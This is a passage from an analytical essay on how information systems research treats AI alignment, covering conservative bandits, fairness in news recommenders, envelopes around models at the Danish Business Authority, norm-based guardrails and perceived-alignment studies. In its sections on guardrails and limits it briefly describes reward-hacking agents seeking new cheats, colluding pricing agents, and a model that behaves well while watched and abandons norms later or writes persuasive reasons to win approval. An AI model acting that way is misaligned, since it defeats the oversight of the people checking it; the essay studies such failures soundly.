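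Suppose a firm with no production costs knows that it can sell at least 100 units at $5, and that each $1 increase in price will lose it between 5 and 20 sales. In fact, it would sell 140 units at $5 and lose 10 sales for each $1 increase.

| Period | Price | Sales the firm can count on | Actual sales | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.00 | 100 | 140 | $700 |
| 2 | $6.00 | 120 | 130 | $780 |
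| 3 | $6.25 | 125 | 127.5 | $797 |

In period 1 the firm sells more than it had counted on, so it can safely charge more in period 2. This repeats until the price settles at about $6.33, with a profit of $802. A firm that knew its demand would charge $9.50 and earn $902.50, so the cautious firm earns about 11 per cent less. Malladi proves that under this strategy prices and profits never fall. The firm changes its price only when the change is sure to raise profit in the same period, so it never gives up current profit to experiment.

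Buyers experience the same safe experiment as a series of price rises, although neither demand nor costs have changed. In the model, their payments appear only as the firm's income. They may still benefit from the firm's caution, since the price usually stays at or below what a fully informed monopolist would charge. The guaranteed limit on lost revenue depends on the firm being right about how price-sensitive buyers could be, and on competitors not reacting.

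### A harm that revenue does not show

Customers can also lose when revenue rises. In the marketing paper *Ethical Bandits*, Rombach, Liberali and Li (2025) simulated bandit algorithms that choose which article to feature on a news site. They used records of about 45 million visits to Yahoo's front page in May 2009, for which Yahoo had picked the articles at random. They split readers into three groups by a sensitive characteristic, with 71 per cent of readers in the majority group and 12 per cent in the minority group.

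Privacy law often prevents a site from using such characteristics, so a typical bandit has no data on readers' groups and learns which article gets the most clicks overall. Rombach and colleagues compared it with an "oracle" that has each reader's group, and with several ethical bandits. The egalitarian one picks articles to help whichever group is worst off. Utility in the table measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the featured articles suit a group's tastes.

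| Bandit | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blind** | 0.98 | 0.46 | 2,708 |
| **Egalitarian** | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2,622 |
| **Oracle** | 0.99 | 0.99 | 3,017 |

The minority did badly under the blind bandit even though its members clicked more often than anyone else, because there were too few of them to affect the total much. When the simulation made the groups equal in size, the minority's utility rose to 1.00 and the majority's fell to 0.69. When all groups liked the same articles, the gap disappeared. The minority's disadvantage therefore depends on the groups differing in both size and taste. Being shown a less interesting article is a mild harm, but the same mechanism would matter more if the site featured jobs or loans.

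Rombach and colleagues did not test a limit on lost revenue, but their figures show what one would permit if clicks stand for revenue. If the site's default is the egalitarian bandit, switching to the blind bandit would raise revenue by 3 per cent, so any such limit would allow it, even though the minority's utility would fall from 0.80 to 0.46. A 10 per cent limit would also allow the reverse switch, which would lose the site 3 per cent of its revenue.

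Strictly speaking, this harm comes from a misspecified objective, which counts clicks regardless of who benefits, and not from a failure of safe exploration. The figures come from the last tenth of the simulation, when the bandits had mostly finished learning, and the blind bandit treats the minority worse as it learns more. Slower or more careful trials would therefore only delay the harm.

The limit can also apply to quantities other than revenue. Moradipari and colleagues show that their method can be adapted to limit a different quantity from the one the algorithm maximises, as long as the company gets feedback on that quantity after each round. A news site could in principle maximise clicks while keeping the minority's utility above 90 per cent of its usual level. But it would have to know which readers belong to the minority, and privacy law restricts that information. To get round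 this with their ethical bandits, Rombach and colleagues suggest that a separate unit in the company, such as its data protection office, hold the group data and pass the algorithm only a weight for each article.

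## Envelopes and guardrails around AI systems in organisations

In conservative bandits, the limit is part of the learning algorithm. IS researchers have studied limits that an organisation places around a system, on which documents reach it, what its answers can trigger, and who may switch it off. They call these limits envelopes or guardrails and rarely use the vocabulary of AI safety. They show how much a system's safety depends on the people around it, but they assume that the system will not try to evade these limits.

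### From the factory floor to software

A robot's work envelope is the space that its arm and tool can reach. Factories mark it with stripes on the floor and keep everyone out. This protects people and also makes the robot's task manageable, because only a few situations can arise inside the stripes. Asatiani, Malo and colleagues (2021), in *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence*, connect the envelope with the principle of requisite variety, which W. Ross Ashby developed in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. In their wording, a robot's logic must have more possible states than its surroundings. If the surroundings are too varied, an engineer can improve the robot or use an envelope to simplify the surroundings.

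Philosophers extended the idea from robots to software. In *AI and the path to envelopment*, Robbins (2020) proposed it as an alternative to requiring every algorithm to be transparent. Some useful systems are black boxes, whose reasoning nobody can follow, but people can confine them to a small physical or virtual environment. To do so, they need to know a system's training data, inputs, outputs, functions and boundaries. Asatiani and colleagues turned this list into five kinds of envelope and looked for them in a Danish government agency.

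| Envelope | What it limits | Robbins's illustration | At the Danish agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Boundary** | Where the system works | A robot vacuum cleaner stays indoors, so it need not cope with puddles | A filter rejects images that are not documents |
| **Training data** | What it learns from | Biased data can pass on stereotypes | Models do not learn from live data |
| **Input** | What information reaches it | A program that suggests clothes uses only reliable weather and calendar data | Staff correct the angle of photographed identity papers |
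| **Output** | What it can do | A self-driving car cannot speed | A model gives a probability and a case worker decides |
| **Function** | What people may use it for | A home assistant handles only a few domestic tasks | None observed |

### Black boxes at the Danish Business Authority

The Danish Business Authority has about 700 staff, keeps a register of some 809,000 companies and receives about 292,000 annual statements a year. It set up a machine learning lab in 2017 to help with the paperwork. Asatiani and colleagues interviewed lab staff and case workers between 2018 and 2020 and examined eight projects. The projects included programs that look for signs of fraud in new companies, predict bankruptcies, and check whether someone has signed the document that establishes a company.

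The agency had to weigh accuracy against explainability. Complex models such as neural networks are often more accurate than simple ones, but people cannot trace the steps that led to their answers as they can with a simple decision tree. An agency must give the sender a reason when it rejects a document, and it may have to defend its decision in court when it dissolves a company.

The lab used a neural network to check signatures. The network gives probabilities for three outcomes: a physical signature, a digital one, or none. When an outside evaluator showed it a picture of a wooden toy animal, it classified the toy as a signed document. In Ashby's terms, the environment had produced a state for which the model had no category. The lab could have trained the network on toys, but other unfamiliar objects could still have caused the same error. It instead added a filter that passes only images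 of paper documents to the network.

Nobody needs to explain the network's calculations, because a case worker can look at the page and see whether it is signed. A data scientist said that staff therefore never have to tell a caller that "the neural network said it because of a variable 644 in the corner".

This argument assumes that someone can quickly check the output, which is not possible in some of the other projects. For example, nobody can look at a new company and see whether it will commit fraud. When an output is hard to judge, the lab passes the case to staff who know the field. A team leader explained that once a person is involved, the law requires the agency to account only for that person's decision, though the agency also wants to explain the model's part in it. This settles who answers for a mistake, but a case worker who cannot test a fraud score may still simply accept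 it.

The agency also decided that its models should not learn while in use. Staff train a model to a certain level and leave it unchanged until they retrain it. The agency therefore does not need a limit on harm during live exploration, such as the one that protects Zonlex's revenue, but its models go out of date. One case worker recalled a wave of fraud involving bakeries. Some departments wanted a program that would find more cases exactly like those already caught, but by then the fraudsters were selling flowers or making computers.

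Case workers can themselves raise or lower the thresholds of certain models and mute a model whose output is useless. The lab then takes the muted model down and retrains it. The lab also prefers several small, loosely connected systems to a single large one, an approach the team leader called "feeding the dragon, organization-wise, with one little biscuit at a time". The aim is to make a fault in one system less likely to spread to the others.

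Asatiani and colleagues heard no discussion of function envelopes, and suggest that regulations had already fixed what each system was for. But they quote a lab leader who was concerned about function, even if nobody at the agency used the word. The leader was worried about the growing use of data on people's incomes, which are secret in Denmark, and wanted extra governance so that the agency would not go "outside our initial intentions".

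The study shows that an agency can use black-box models in this way. It gives no error rates from before and after the envelopes were introduced, so it cannot show how much safer they made the models. The agency also paid half the salary of one co-author, a doctoral student, which gave the team unusually good access but less distance from the agency. The categories are loose, too. A quotation about the agency's 160 or so rules for checking annual reports illustrates a boundary envelope in the main text but a "model-choice" envelope, which is not one of the five, in an appendix.

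Asatiani and colleagues add a caution from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. When data are limited, many models are about equally accurate, and there is a good chance that people can understand at least one of them. An organisation should look hard for such a model before it builds an envelope around a black box.

### Checking systems after launch

Retraining helps only if somebody notices that a model needs it. In *The Danish Business Authority's Approach to the Ongoing Evaluation of AI Systems*, Krancher, Nagbøl and Müller (2025) returned to the agency to describe how it keeps evaluating its systems. They were concerned with drift, where a system that works well at launch may make increasingly inaccurate or biased decisions as the world around it changes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* called much the same thing distributional shift and looked for models that could recognise unfamiliar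 conditions, whereas the Danish approach makes the organisation responsible for noticing the problem.

The agency had been working on this for years. *X-RAI* (Nagbøl and Müller, 2020) presented four frameworks, developed at the agency, for quality assurance and evaluation of models already in use. The name combines X-rays, for transparency, with responsibility and explainable AI. A later version, *X-RAI* (2024), covers the management and documentation of an AI system over its whole life. The agency also helped fund this research, giving 956,657 kroner to the project behind the 2025 article, according to the IT University of Copenhagen. These accounts therefore come from researchers who worked closely with the organisation they describe.

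Any such evaluation has to include cases that seem to have gone well. Suppose the signature checker receives 1,000 documents, of which 100 are unsigned, and it marks 95 of those 100 as unsigned. If staff review only the marked documents, they can correct every false alarm but will never see the five unsigned documents the model missed. To find those, they would also have to review documents the model passed. A random fifth of the passed documents would contain one of the five on average. Asatiani and colleagues write that a case worker always verifies a model's suggested decision, but a case worker's description of the signature checker leaves it unclear whether that includes documents the model has passed.

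### Norms as guardrails

An envelope suits a model with one narrow job. *Guardrails for Human-AI Ecologies* (Grisold, Berente and Seidel, 2025) considers settings in which many people and AI-based agents interact. Nobody can write a rule for every encounter in such an "ecology", so its members coordinate partly through social norms.

A social norm is a shared rule that people follow largely because they expect others to. Formal law also depends on such expectations. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that even the clearest statute has force only as long as police officers, judges and presidents go along with it.

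Grisold and colleagues use predictive processing, a theory from cognitive science, to explain how norms persist and change. An agent has a predictive model, a set of expectations about what will happen, including what others will do. The prediction error is the difference between what the agent expected and what happened. While everyone behaves as expected, the errors stay small and the existing norm grows stronger. In an unfamiliar situation, the predictions fail, the agents revise their models, and a new norm that nobody chose can emerge.

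An invented hospital shows how this could go wrong. A delivery robot slows down for people in the corridor, but it also estimates the chance, p, that a person will step aside. After each encounter it updates the estimate:

new p = p + 0.2 × (outcome − p)

The outcome is 1 if the person steps aside and 0 if not, and the part in brackets is the prediction error. The robot's estimate, p, starts at 0.5. If four people in a row step aside, p rises to 0.60, 0.68, 0.74 and 0.80. Suppose the robot stops slowing down once p is above 0.75. People learn to get out of its way, and each time they do, they confirm its prediction. People now give way to robots, although nobody decided that they should, and the next person may be on crutches and unable to move aside in time.

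Grisold and colleagues offer design principles for managing this process. Managers and developers should encode norms so that they can evolve, monitor the outcomes, and intervene when necessary. The hospital could program the robot to give way at first and let staff and robots work out where it should wait. It could then count near misses and reset the robot's estimate if near misses became more frequent. New norms must not be harmful and must stay within guardrails that managers set with values such as human safety in mind. By the time MIS Quarterly published the paper in December 2025, its subtitle included "Design for Predictability", which is a sensible aim if coordination depends on agents anticipating one another.

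People may find this harder with machines than with other people. *Predicting the Machine*, a preprint on cooperation between humans and AI, suggests that such cooperation may fail because people cannot accurately predict what an AI system will do. It reports that the gap narrows when people think of the system's behaviour in terms of intentions.

Predictable behaviour can still do harm. The vending machine agents' price cartel also rested on a norm, and it harmed customers more when its members could predict one another better. Managers might tolerate such a norm if it were profitable, since the theory lets them choose the values. Intervention may also come too late. In Vaid's experiments, most agents still copied a teammate's cheat after learning that an audit had overturned it.

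### How a norm differs from a filter

Software vendors often use "guardrail" for a filter that inspects a model's outputs one at a time and blocks the bad ones. Such a filter would not have caught the problem in the hospital, where each of the robot's movements was permissible and the harm came from what people and robots had learned to expect of each other. A filter also stays the same until someone edits it, whereas a norm shifts as the agents learn.

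The filter has the clear advantage that it can stop the first bad output, while a manager who monitors norms has to wait for a pattern. A company that wants its chatbot never to reveal a customer's card number should block the number rather than rely on an evolving norm.

In law, "guardrails" can mean nearly the opposite. *Leashes Not Guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) uses the word for rigid regulatory barriers and recommends flexible "leashes" instead. A leash lets a dog explore but protects others only while someone holds it. Norms that evolve under a manager's supervision are more like this leash than a roadside guardrail.

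### Where the ideas came from

Asatiani and colleagues cite no AI safety research. The Bostrom and Russell in their reference list are R. Bostrom, who wrote about information systems, and C. Russell, who wrote about explanations in AI, not Nick Bostrom, the philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, and Stuart Russell. The paper mentions "negative side-effects", the name of the first problem in "Concrete Problems", but its example is undetected bias, not damage like the broken vase in "Concrete Problems".

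The envelope therefore seems to have reached IS research from robotics and philosophy, without passing through AI safety. The two literatures may still share a distant origin in cybernetics. Ashby worked in that field, and Norbert Wiener, whose 1960 warning alignment researchers often quote, was one of its founders.

Grisold and colleagues base their theory on predictive processing and research on social norms, neither of which began in AI safety. This also suggests an independent route, but less conclusively, because scholars can take a theory from one field and a problem from another.

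Some alignment researchers have been moving towards a similar view. Gillian Hadfield, who helped develop the comparison between reward functions and incomplete contracts, argues in *Alignment is social* that AI systems should fit social processes and institutions, and that engineers are wrong to think of alignment as fitting a system to an individual user.

### What the organisation adds

The four questions for comparing uses of "alignment" work here too, although neither paper depends on the word.

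| | Sociotechnical envelopment | Norm-based guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| **What is aligned** | A model with a narrow task, together with the staff and data around it | Dealings among people and AI agents |
| **To what** | The agency's legal duties and the needs of the people it deals with | Values that managers choose, such as human safety |
| **How failure arises** | The model meets cases it cannot handle, or learns from biased or outdated data | Agents mispredict one another or settle into a harmful norm |
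| **Remedy** | Restrict its data, tasks and powers; check, mute and retrain it | Encode norms that can evolve, monitor them and intervene |

Most of these failures come from acting on too little knowledge. The toy animal, for example, fooled a model that had the right objective. An envelope gives much less protection against a wrong objective. If the agency trained its fraud program to find companies like those it had caught before, the program could keep looking for bakeries without crossing any boundary.

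The organisational view is most useful for showing who does what. In technical work on oversight, the overseer is often a single person who approves or stops an action. At the Danish agency, case workers propose problems and are responsible for whether a model's answers are right. The lab builds a prototype, a steering committee decides whether to use it, and outside consultants install and maintain it. Mistakes can happen at each handover. For instance, if the consultants changed the format of incoming images, a filter that had worked in the lab might start rejecting genuine documents, and a developer who tested only the neural network would not find the fault.

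### Systems that push against their limits

Asatiani and colleagues describe machine learning models as operating "mindlessly", and their envelopes rely on this assumption. It is fair for the Danish projects, because the signature checker has nothing to gain from getting a toy past the filter and the only opponents in the study are human fraudsters.

Agents that search for ways to reach a goal often look for another way to cheat when one is blocked, according to Rogero's survey of reward hacking. Norms have the same problem. A model of the kind that worries Rauba and colleagues could follow every norm while people were watching and abandon them later, and monitoring would show small prediction errors until then.

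The factory envelope works because the robot's surroundings are simpler than its program. When the organisation has to control the agent itself, Ashby's principle becomes a disadvantage, because the people in charge need a response to everything the agent might try. They cannot contain it if they leave even one way out.

The last Danish envelope is the human check. A case worker who looks for a signature can trust the page because the model has no influence over what is on it. This check would also become less reliable if the agency instead used a language model that wrote reasons for its recommendations, and trained it with a reward for each recommendation that case workers accepted. Acceptance would be a proxy for being right, so the model could raise its score by writing more persuasive reasons for bad decisions. The case workers' approval would then no longer be an independent check.

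## Misalignment as a mismatch that people perceive

Behavioural IS researchers study how people respond to technology, mostly through surveys and experiments. Some now use "alignment" to describe how a system appears to people. They call a system aligned if it seems to share a person's values or keep an organisation's promises, and they use this perception to predict whether people, such as case workers who receive a model's recommendations, will trust the system and follow its advice. Their main concern is that people may reject a system, while AI safety researchers worry more that people will accept one that pursues the wrong goal.

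### Moral alignment in the eye of the recruiter

In *Smart but Not Moral?*, Ernst, Gutmann and colleagues (2026) define moral alignment as the match a person perceives between the values in an AI system's "decision logic" and their own moral intuitions. They propose research on how moral alignment affects people's trust in AI, their reliance on it and their acceptance of its decisions. The three-page paper, published in the proceedings of the European Conference on Information Systems, reports no experiment, sample, measures or results, so its claims about trust and reliance are still hypotheses.

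Ernst and colleagues take their account of moral intuitions from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped develop. According to the theory, moral judgement rests on a few basic concerns (care, loyalty, authority, purity and fairness), which people weigh differently. Later work split fairness into equality (the same treatment or outcomes for everyone) and proportionality (rewards according to merit).

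Suppose a hiring program ranks applicants strictly by test scores. A recruiter who cares most about proportionality will probably approve. A colleague who cares most about equality may object that applicants from poor schools had less chance to prepare. The program is then morally aligned for the recruiter and misaligned for the colleague, although both are judging the same ranking.

Ernst and colleagues conclude that a system cannot be equally aligned with everyone it concerns. They expect the people who make the final decision to matter most, because those people can override the system. This is a useful point about power, and it resembles the conflicts of interest that LaCroix places on the axis of principals. But the definition combines the values that guide the program's decisions with the values the recruiter thinks guide them, and the two can differ.

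Ernst and colleagues give the example of LinkedIn users who complained that the site's ranking system had unfairly reduced the reach of their posts. They acknowledge that such complaints are not definitive evidence of bias. Under their definition, however, a user's belief that the ranking is unfair already counts as moral misalignment, even if an audit finds no bias.

### When a company's AI contradicts its policy

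*When Talk and Walk Diverge* (Ghasemaghaei, 2026) uses "organizational-AI misalignment" to mean an inconsistency between a company's stated policy (the "Talk") and its AI system's recommendation (the "Walk"). For example, a company might promise inclusive hiring while its AI keeps recommending candidates from the same narrow group. The study, published in the *Journal of Management Information Systems*, used 349 employees' responses to a hiring scenario.

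The explanation comes from research on employment. A psychological contract is what people believe an organisation owes them, whether or not it is written down, and a breach is the sense that the organisation has not kept its side. Ghasemaghaei found that misalignment significantly increased this sense of breach. Breach in turn lowered integrity-based trust, which is trust in the AI's principles rather than its competence, and made employees less willing to rely on the recommendation. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

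When employees saw the AI as less opaque, their trust was more likely to turn into reliance, but they also reacted more negatively to a breach. The stated policy either prioritised performance or emphasised diversity, and value-laden messages made the backlash worse when the AI contradicted them. Ghasemaghaei added the analysis of policy wording afterwards, so that result needs a separate test.

Unlike moral alignment in the conference paper, this kind of misalignment starts outside the employee's mind, because anyone can compare the policy with the recommendation. But the comparison does not show which of them is at fault. A company that promised inclusive hiring could make the two consistent by retraining its AI or by withdrawing the promise, but only retraining would change who gets the job. Ghasemaghaei recommends keeping Talk and Walk "visibly consistent" and managing what users expect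 about opacity. A company could follow the second recommendation without correcting anything in the system, because it is about perceptions. Consultants who advise companies to match AI with their values leave them with the same choice.

The same journal had connected alignment with trust two years earlier. In *Relationship Between Trust in the Artificial Intelligence Creator*, Saffarizadeh, Keil and Maruping (2024) ran four randomised experiments on whether trust in an AI system's creator carries over to the system. It carried over more strongly when the creator could steer the system, and less strongly when users could steer it or when it acted autonomously. This makes sense, since a creator's reputation is a poor guide to a system whose goals someone else can set. Saffarizadeh and colleagues also ask developers to consider whose goals and values a system should follow, which retains a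 central question of AI alignment. But the outcome they measure is trust, and a user can trust a creator who has chosen a bad objective.

In the *Editorial Introduction* to that issue, Zwass (2024) also raised the older worry that autonomous AI systems might threaten humanity's existence. A few paragraphs later, when introducing the trust experiments, Zwass wrote of alignment between trust in the producer and trust in the system. This alignment is a relation between two attitudes and does not concern what the system is trying to do.

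Some related studies do not use the word "misalignment". In an experiment with 432 employees, Ansari and Ghasemaghaei (2026, *Partner or Rival?*) found that greater conflict between a person's judgement and an AI's recommendation increased cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. "Conflict" is arguably the better term, because it does not suggest that either side is right.

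### Why measure perceptions at all?

*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire on perceived value alignment because users cannot inspect a system's internal objectives and can only judge the behaviour they see, and their judgement affects how they use the system. The questionnaire also avoids LaCroix's objection that measuring misalignment would require a formula for the true objective, since asking users for their opinion requires no such formula.

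They started with 1,429 questionnaire items from earlier studies of subjects such as teamwork and shared understanding. After removing duplicates and irrelevant items, they asked seven experts to rate the remaining 274, and then had about 600 people apply the best 106 to scenarios such as a household robot and a photo editor. The final scale has 13 items in two groups:

- **Value understanding** asks whether the system seems to grasp what matters to the user. One item is "[This system/agent] can put itself in my shoes."
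- **Value manifestation** asks whether its actions fit what the user wants. One item, which counts against the system, is "I reject [this system/agent]'s preferred action."

To test the scale, Hegemann and colleagues showed people videos of a self-driving car turning left. In one video the car waited for oncoming traffic to stop, and in the other it turned riskily. Scores for value manifestation differed between the videos by about 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect. People's perceptions followed a real difference in the car's behaviour, but that difference was visible to every viewer.

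A second pair of scenarios shows how broad the concept has become. In one, a travel assistant planned a budget trip to London, England. In the other, it mistook the destination for London, Ontario, and ignored the request for low prices. Choosing the wrong London is an error about a word, and is weak evidence of whether the assistant shares the traveller's values. The scale also overlaps with trust. Its two parts correlate at 0.64 and 0.60 with a standard measure of trust in automation. These correlations are too low to make the measures indistinguishable, but high enough that a researcher who uses perceived alignment to predict trust may partly be predicting trust from itself.

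The paper's opening example shows what a questionnaire can miss. An assistant answers a professor's email and refuses a student an extension after a family emergency because the professor has refused extensions before, but the professor would have made an exception this time. In effect, the assistant used past refusals as a proxy for the professor's values. If the professor never sees the email, the assistant will seem to them as well aligned as before.

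People may not even want an adviser that agrees with them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and then gave each of them three AI advisers for eight everyday dilemmas. One dilemma was whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. For someone who puts kindness above achievement, the advisers worked as follows:

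| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Matches decision and reason** | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| **Matches decision only** | Go to the party | It strengthens your reputation | 29% |
| **Matches reason only** | Stay at home | Friendship lasts if you don't overextend yourself | 40% |

The most popular adviser appealed to people's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. Park and colleagues suggest that people look to advice for alternatives as well as confirmation. But they inferred the favoured decision from a questionnaire instead of asking participants what they would do. Some people who value kindness may have already wanted to stay at home, in which case the popular adviser was agreeing with them.

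The preference disappeared when participants chose advisers for new tasks. The share who refused every adviser also rose as the AI's role grew, from 12 per cent when they would only consult it to 27 per cent when it would draft a message and 38 per cent when it would act for them. A match with someone's values therefore doesn't guarantee that they will use an AI. All three advisers matched in at least one of two respects, so the experiment cannot show how many more people would have refused an adviser that matched in neither.

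### Perceived fairness and measured bias

*It's only fair when I think it's fair* (Zipperling, Deck and colleagues, 2025) compared what people thought of an AI system with how it behaved. It preceded the conference paper on moral alignment and shares two authors with it. It analysed 134 participants in an experiment on credit and 132 in another on parole. For each of ten loan applicants, participants in the credit experiment made a first judgement, saw an AI recommendation, and then made a final decision. One version of the AI approved 40 per cent of both men and women, while the other approved 60 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women. Both versions were right 80 per cent of the time.

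Their main measure compares the acceptance rates of the person, before any advice, with those of the AI:

alignment = 1 − ½ × (difference for men + difference for women)

A participant who approves 60 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women scores 1 − ½ × (0 + 0) = 1 with the biased AI and 1 − ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.8 with the even-handed AI. In the credit experiment, a rise of 0.2 in this score nearly doubled the estimated odds of a more favourable fairness rating. In both experiments, people also overrode the AI less often when it matched them better. Zipperling and colleagues conclude that people tend to find an AI fair when it shares their biases, and that human oversight can turn fair recommendations into unfair decisions.

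This conclusion is plausible, but the measure covers more than gender bias. A lenient participant might approve 80 per cent of both men and women. Neither that person nor the even-handed AI treats the sexes differently, yet the pair's score is 1 − ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.6. A second measure compared only the gaps between men and women, so these two would match perfectly on it. This second measure had no significant effect on overrides in either experiment, and affected fairness ratings only in the parole experiment. The analysis included both measures at once, and if the gender gaps match equally well, the first measure can vary only with overall leniency. Participants may therefore have been reacting to an AI that was stricter or more generous than they were.

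Counting overrides is also a flawed way to measure reliance, because people who would have made the same decision without the AI appear to rely on it. Some of the link between alignment and reliance may therefore exist only because people who agreed with the AI at the start still agreed at the end.

### Seeming aligned and being aligned

The two versions of the AI in the credit experiment show how appearance can differ from reality. The following repayment figures are invented. A bank has 100 male and 100 female applicants, and 40 in each group would repay a loan. A repaid loan earns the bank $100 and a default costs it $300. The loan officer, working alone, approves 60 men and 20 women.

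System A learned to reproduce the officer's past approvals, and System B learned to predict repayment. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table assumes System B's predictions are always right. It also assumes the best case for System A, in which its approvals include as many good borrowers as possible.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| **Men and women approved** | 60 and 20 | 40 and 40 |
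| **Match with the officer** | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| **Loans repaid** | 60 | 80 |
| **Defaults** | 20 | 0 |
| **Bank's profit** | $0 | $8,000 |

System A seems aligned but is misspecified. The officer sees familiar decisions and has no reason to complain, while the bank earns nothing and 20 women who would have repaid are denied loans. The proxy is at fault, as it is in a recruitment program trained on past hiring.

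System B seems misaligned but serves the officer and the bank well. It recommends refusing 20 men the officer would have approved and approving 20 women the officer would have refused. If the officer overrides all 40 recommendations, the bank is back to 60 repaid loans, 20 defaults and no profit.

That last step is the best argument for studying perceptions. The better system is worth $8,000 only if the officer follows it, so its designers have to consider how the officer perceives it. The bank could improve perceived alignment by making System B approve more men and fewer women, but that would reduce profit. Showing the officer which past borrowers repaid would be better, because it could correct the officer's perception without changing the system.

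*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) offers a model that fits this case, in which the accuracy of people's judgements depends on whether a system provides relevant cues and whether people notice and use them. People can see at once that a left turn is risky, but they cannot see whether a loan applicant will repay, and the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

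### Measuring whether a model decides as the organisation does

In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) infer alignment from decisions rather than perceptions. They ask whether a language model gives each piece of information the same importance as a particular organisation does. A model might reach the organisation's conclusion for different reasons, which a count of correct answers would not reveal.

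Their method adapts the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik inspired and researchers have long used to study expert judgement. It treats a judgement as a weighted sum of cues, the facts about a case:

J = β₀ + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + …

Each C is a cue and each β is its weight. Weller and Barkett estimate one set of weights from the organisation's past decisions and another from the model's decisions. They calculate the cosine similarity of the two sets, which is 1 if the weights have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed.

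Suppose a bank gives savings a weight of 3 and steady employment a weight of 4. For a model with weights of 4 and 3, the similarity is

(3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96

where each 5 is the length of a set of weights, √(3² + 4²). A model that gives savings a weight of 4 but counts steady employment against applicants, with a weight of −3, scores (12 − 12) / 25 = 0.

The first test used 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. Across ten language models, similarity to the court ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini, and did not track the models' prices or general benchmark scores. Models that weighted the cues more like the court also predicted its decisions better, with a correlation of 0.85. Telling the models how the court had weighted the cues raised GPT-5.4-nano's similarity by 0.91. GPT-5.4-mini had also coded the cases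 into cues, which could have favoured it, but Grok 4.1 Fast did almost as well.

The second test used a well-known set of German consumer credit decisions, and the models did much worse. On a sample with equal numbers of good and bad risks, five models were right in 44 to 54 per cent of cases, about as often as a coin toss. A simple statistical model of the bank's decisions reached 71.5 per cent. The five models' similarity to the bank's weights ranged from −0.25 to 0.06. DeepSeek-v3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini were almost equally accurate, but DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5 per cent of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68 per cent.

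A more basic problem is that the bank's policy may itself be discriminatory. The bank's past decisions gave an applicant's sex and marital status a relative weight of 0.16, and foreign-worker status 0.13, about as much as housing or length of employment. Weller and Barkett warn that a model which matched this policy perfectly might be "faithfully reproducing institutional discrimination". Their method can therefore show how far a model has to move to match a legitimate policy, or serve as an audit when the policy is suspect. In an audit, a high score may mean that the model has reproduced the discrimination.

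Weller and Barkett measure alignment against a policy estimated from what an organisation did, whereas Ghasemaghaei starts from what it professes. If a lender promises equal treatment but has a record of discrimination, a model that copies that record would score close to 1 on Weller and Barkett's measure but be misaligned on Ghasemaghaei's.

When Weller and Barkett told the models about the bank's policy, the models gave more weight to ordinary financial cues. The average weight on the checking account, for example, rose from 0.18 to 0.35. The weight on foreign-worker status fell in four of the five models, and the weights on sex and marital status barely changed. Weller and Barkett describe this as resistance to the protected attributes, possibly a result of safety training, but add that the models may be unable to adopt an arbitrary policy or bad at the task. Because the weights are relative,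 the figure for foreign-worker status could also have fallen because the models gave more weight to checking accounts, even if they treated foreign workers exactly as before.

The method also captures only the cues that researchers have coded, and only their separate effects. For example, a simple weighted sum cannot express the policy of a bank that worries about long loans only when applicants have no savings.

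Weller and Barkett had no employees judge the models, so their study does not show whether users would perceive a well-aligned model as aligned, though one result suggests they might not. When the models labelled how important each cue was, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8 per cent of cases, but the relative weight inferred from its decisions was 0.15 without the bank's policy and 0.03 with it. A loan officer who relied on the labels could wrongly conclude that the model gave this status heavy weight. The officer could also miss discrimination if a model that relied on this status labelled it as unimportant.

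## What practitioners are told about alignment and what they understand

Managers and engineers who don't read machine learning papers can still read about alignment in advice from analyst firms, software vendors, consultants and the business press. These publishers usually have something to sell, so their advice is better evidence of how businesses use the word than of what it means. Some explain clearly how a system can go wrong by pursuing a bad measure, but then recommend remedies that don't change the measure. Researchers know much less about how readers understand this advice, because they have rarely asked practitioners what alignment means to them.

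### Forrester's business definition

Forrester sells technology research and advice to companies. Forrester's *We're Launching Research On AI Alignment And Trust* starts from a definition by Richard Ngo of OpenAI, in which alignment means ensuring that AI systems "pursue goals that match human values or interests". *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses the same words to introduce an argument that future systems could learn to deceive people and seek power.

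Forrester then gives its own version, "interpreted for business", in which AI should be "achieving its intended goals", should not act in unintended and harmful ways, and should adhere to "organizational values". This version replaces human values with the organisation's values, and the goals a system pursues with the goals it achieves. Achieving a goal is different from pursuing it, because an agent that behaves well only while people are checking it achieves its intended goals until the checks stop, even though it was never pursuing them.

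Forrester narrowed the definition again in the finished research. *Trusted AI Begins And Ends With Alignment* recommends "align by design", a way of developing systems that "meet intended business goals while adhering to company values, standards, and guidelines". The post still discusses harm to customers elsewhere, but the definition no longer mentions it. A company whose standards permitted misleading sales talk could fully meet this definition, much as it could achieve business–IT alignment.

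### Outer and inner alignment

Forrester divides misalignment into outer, inner and user misalignment. The first two terms come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which distinguishes between what the programmers want, the objective that training uses to score the system, and the goal that the trained system pursues. Outer alignment means matching the training objective to what the programmers want, and inner alignment means matching the learned goal to the training objective.

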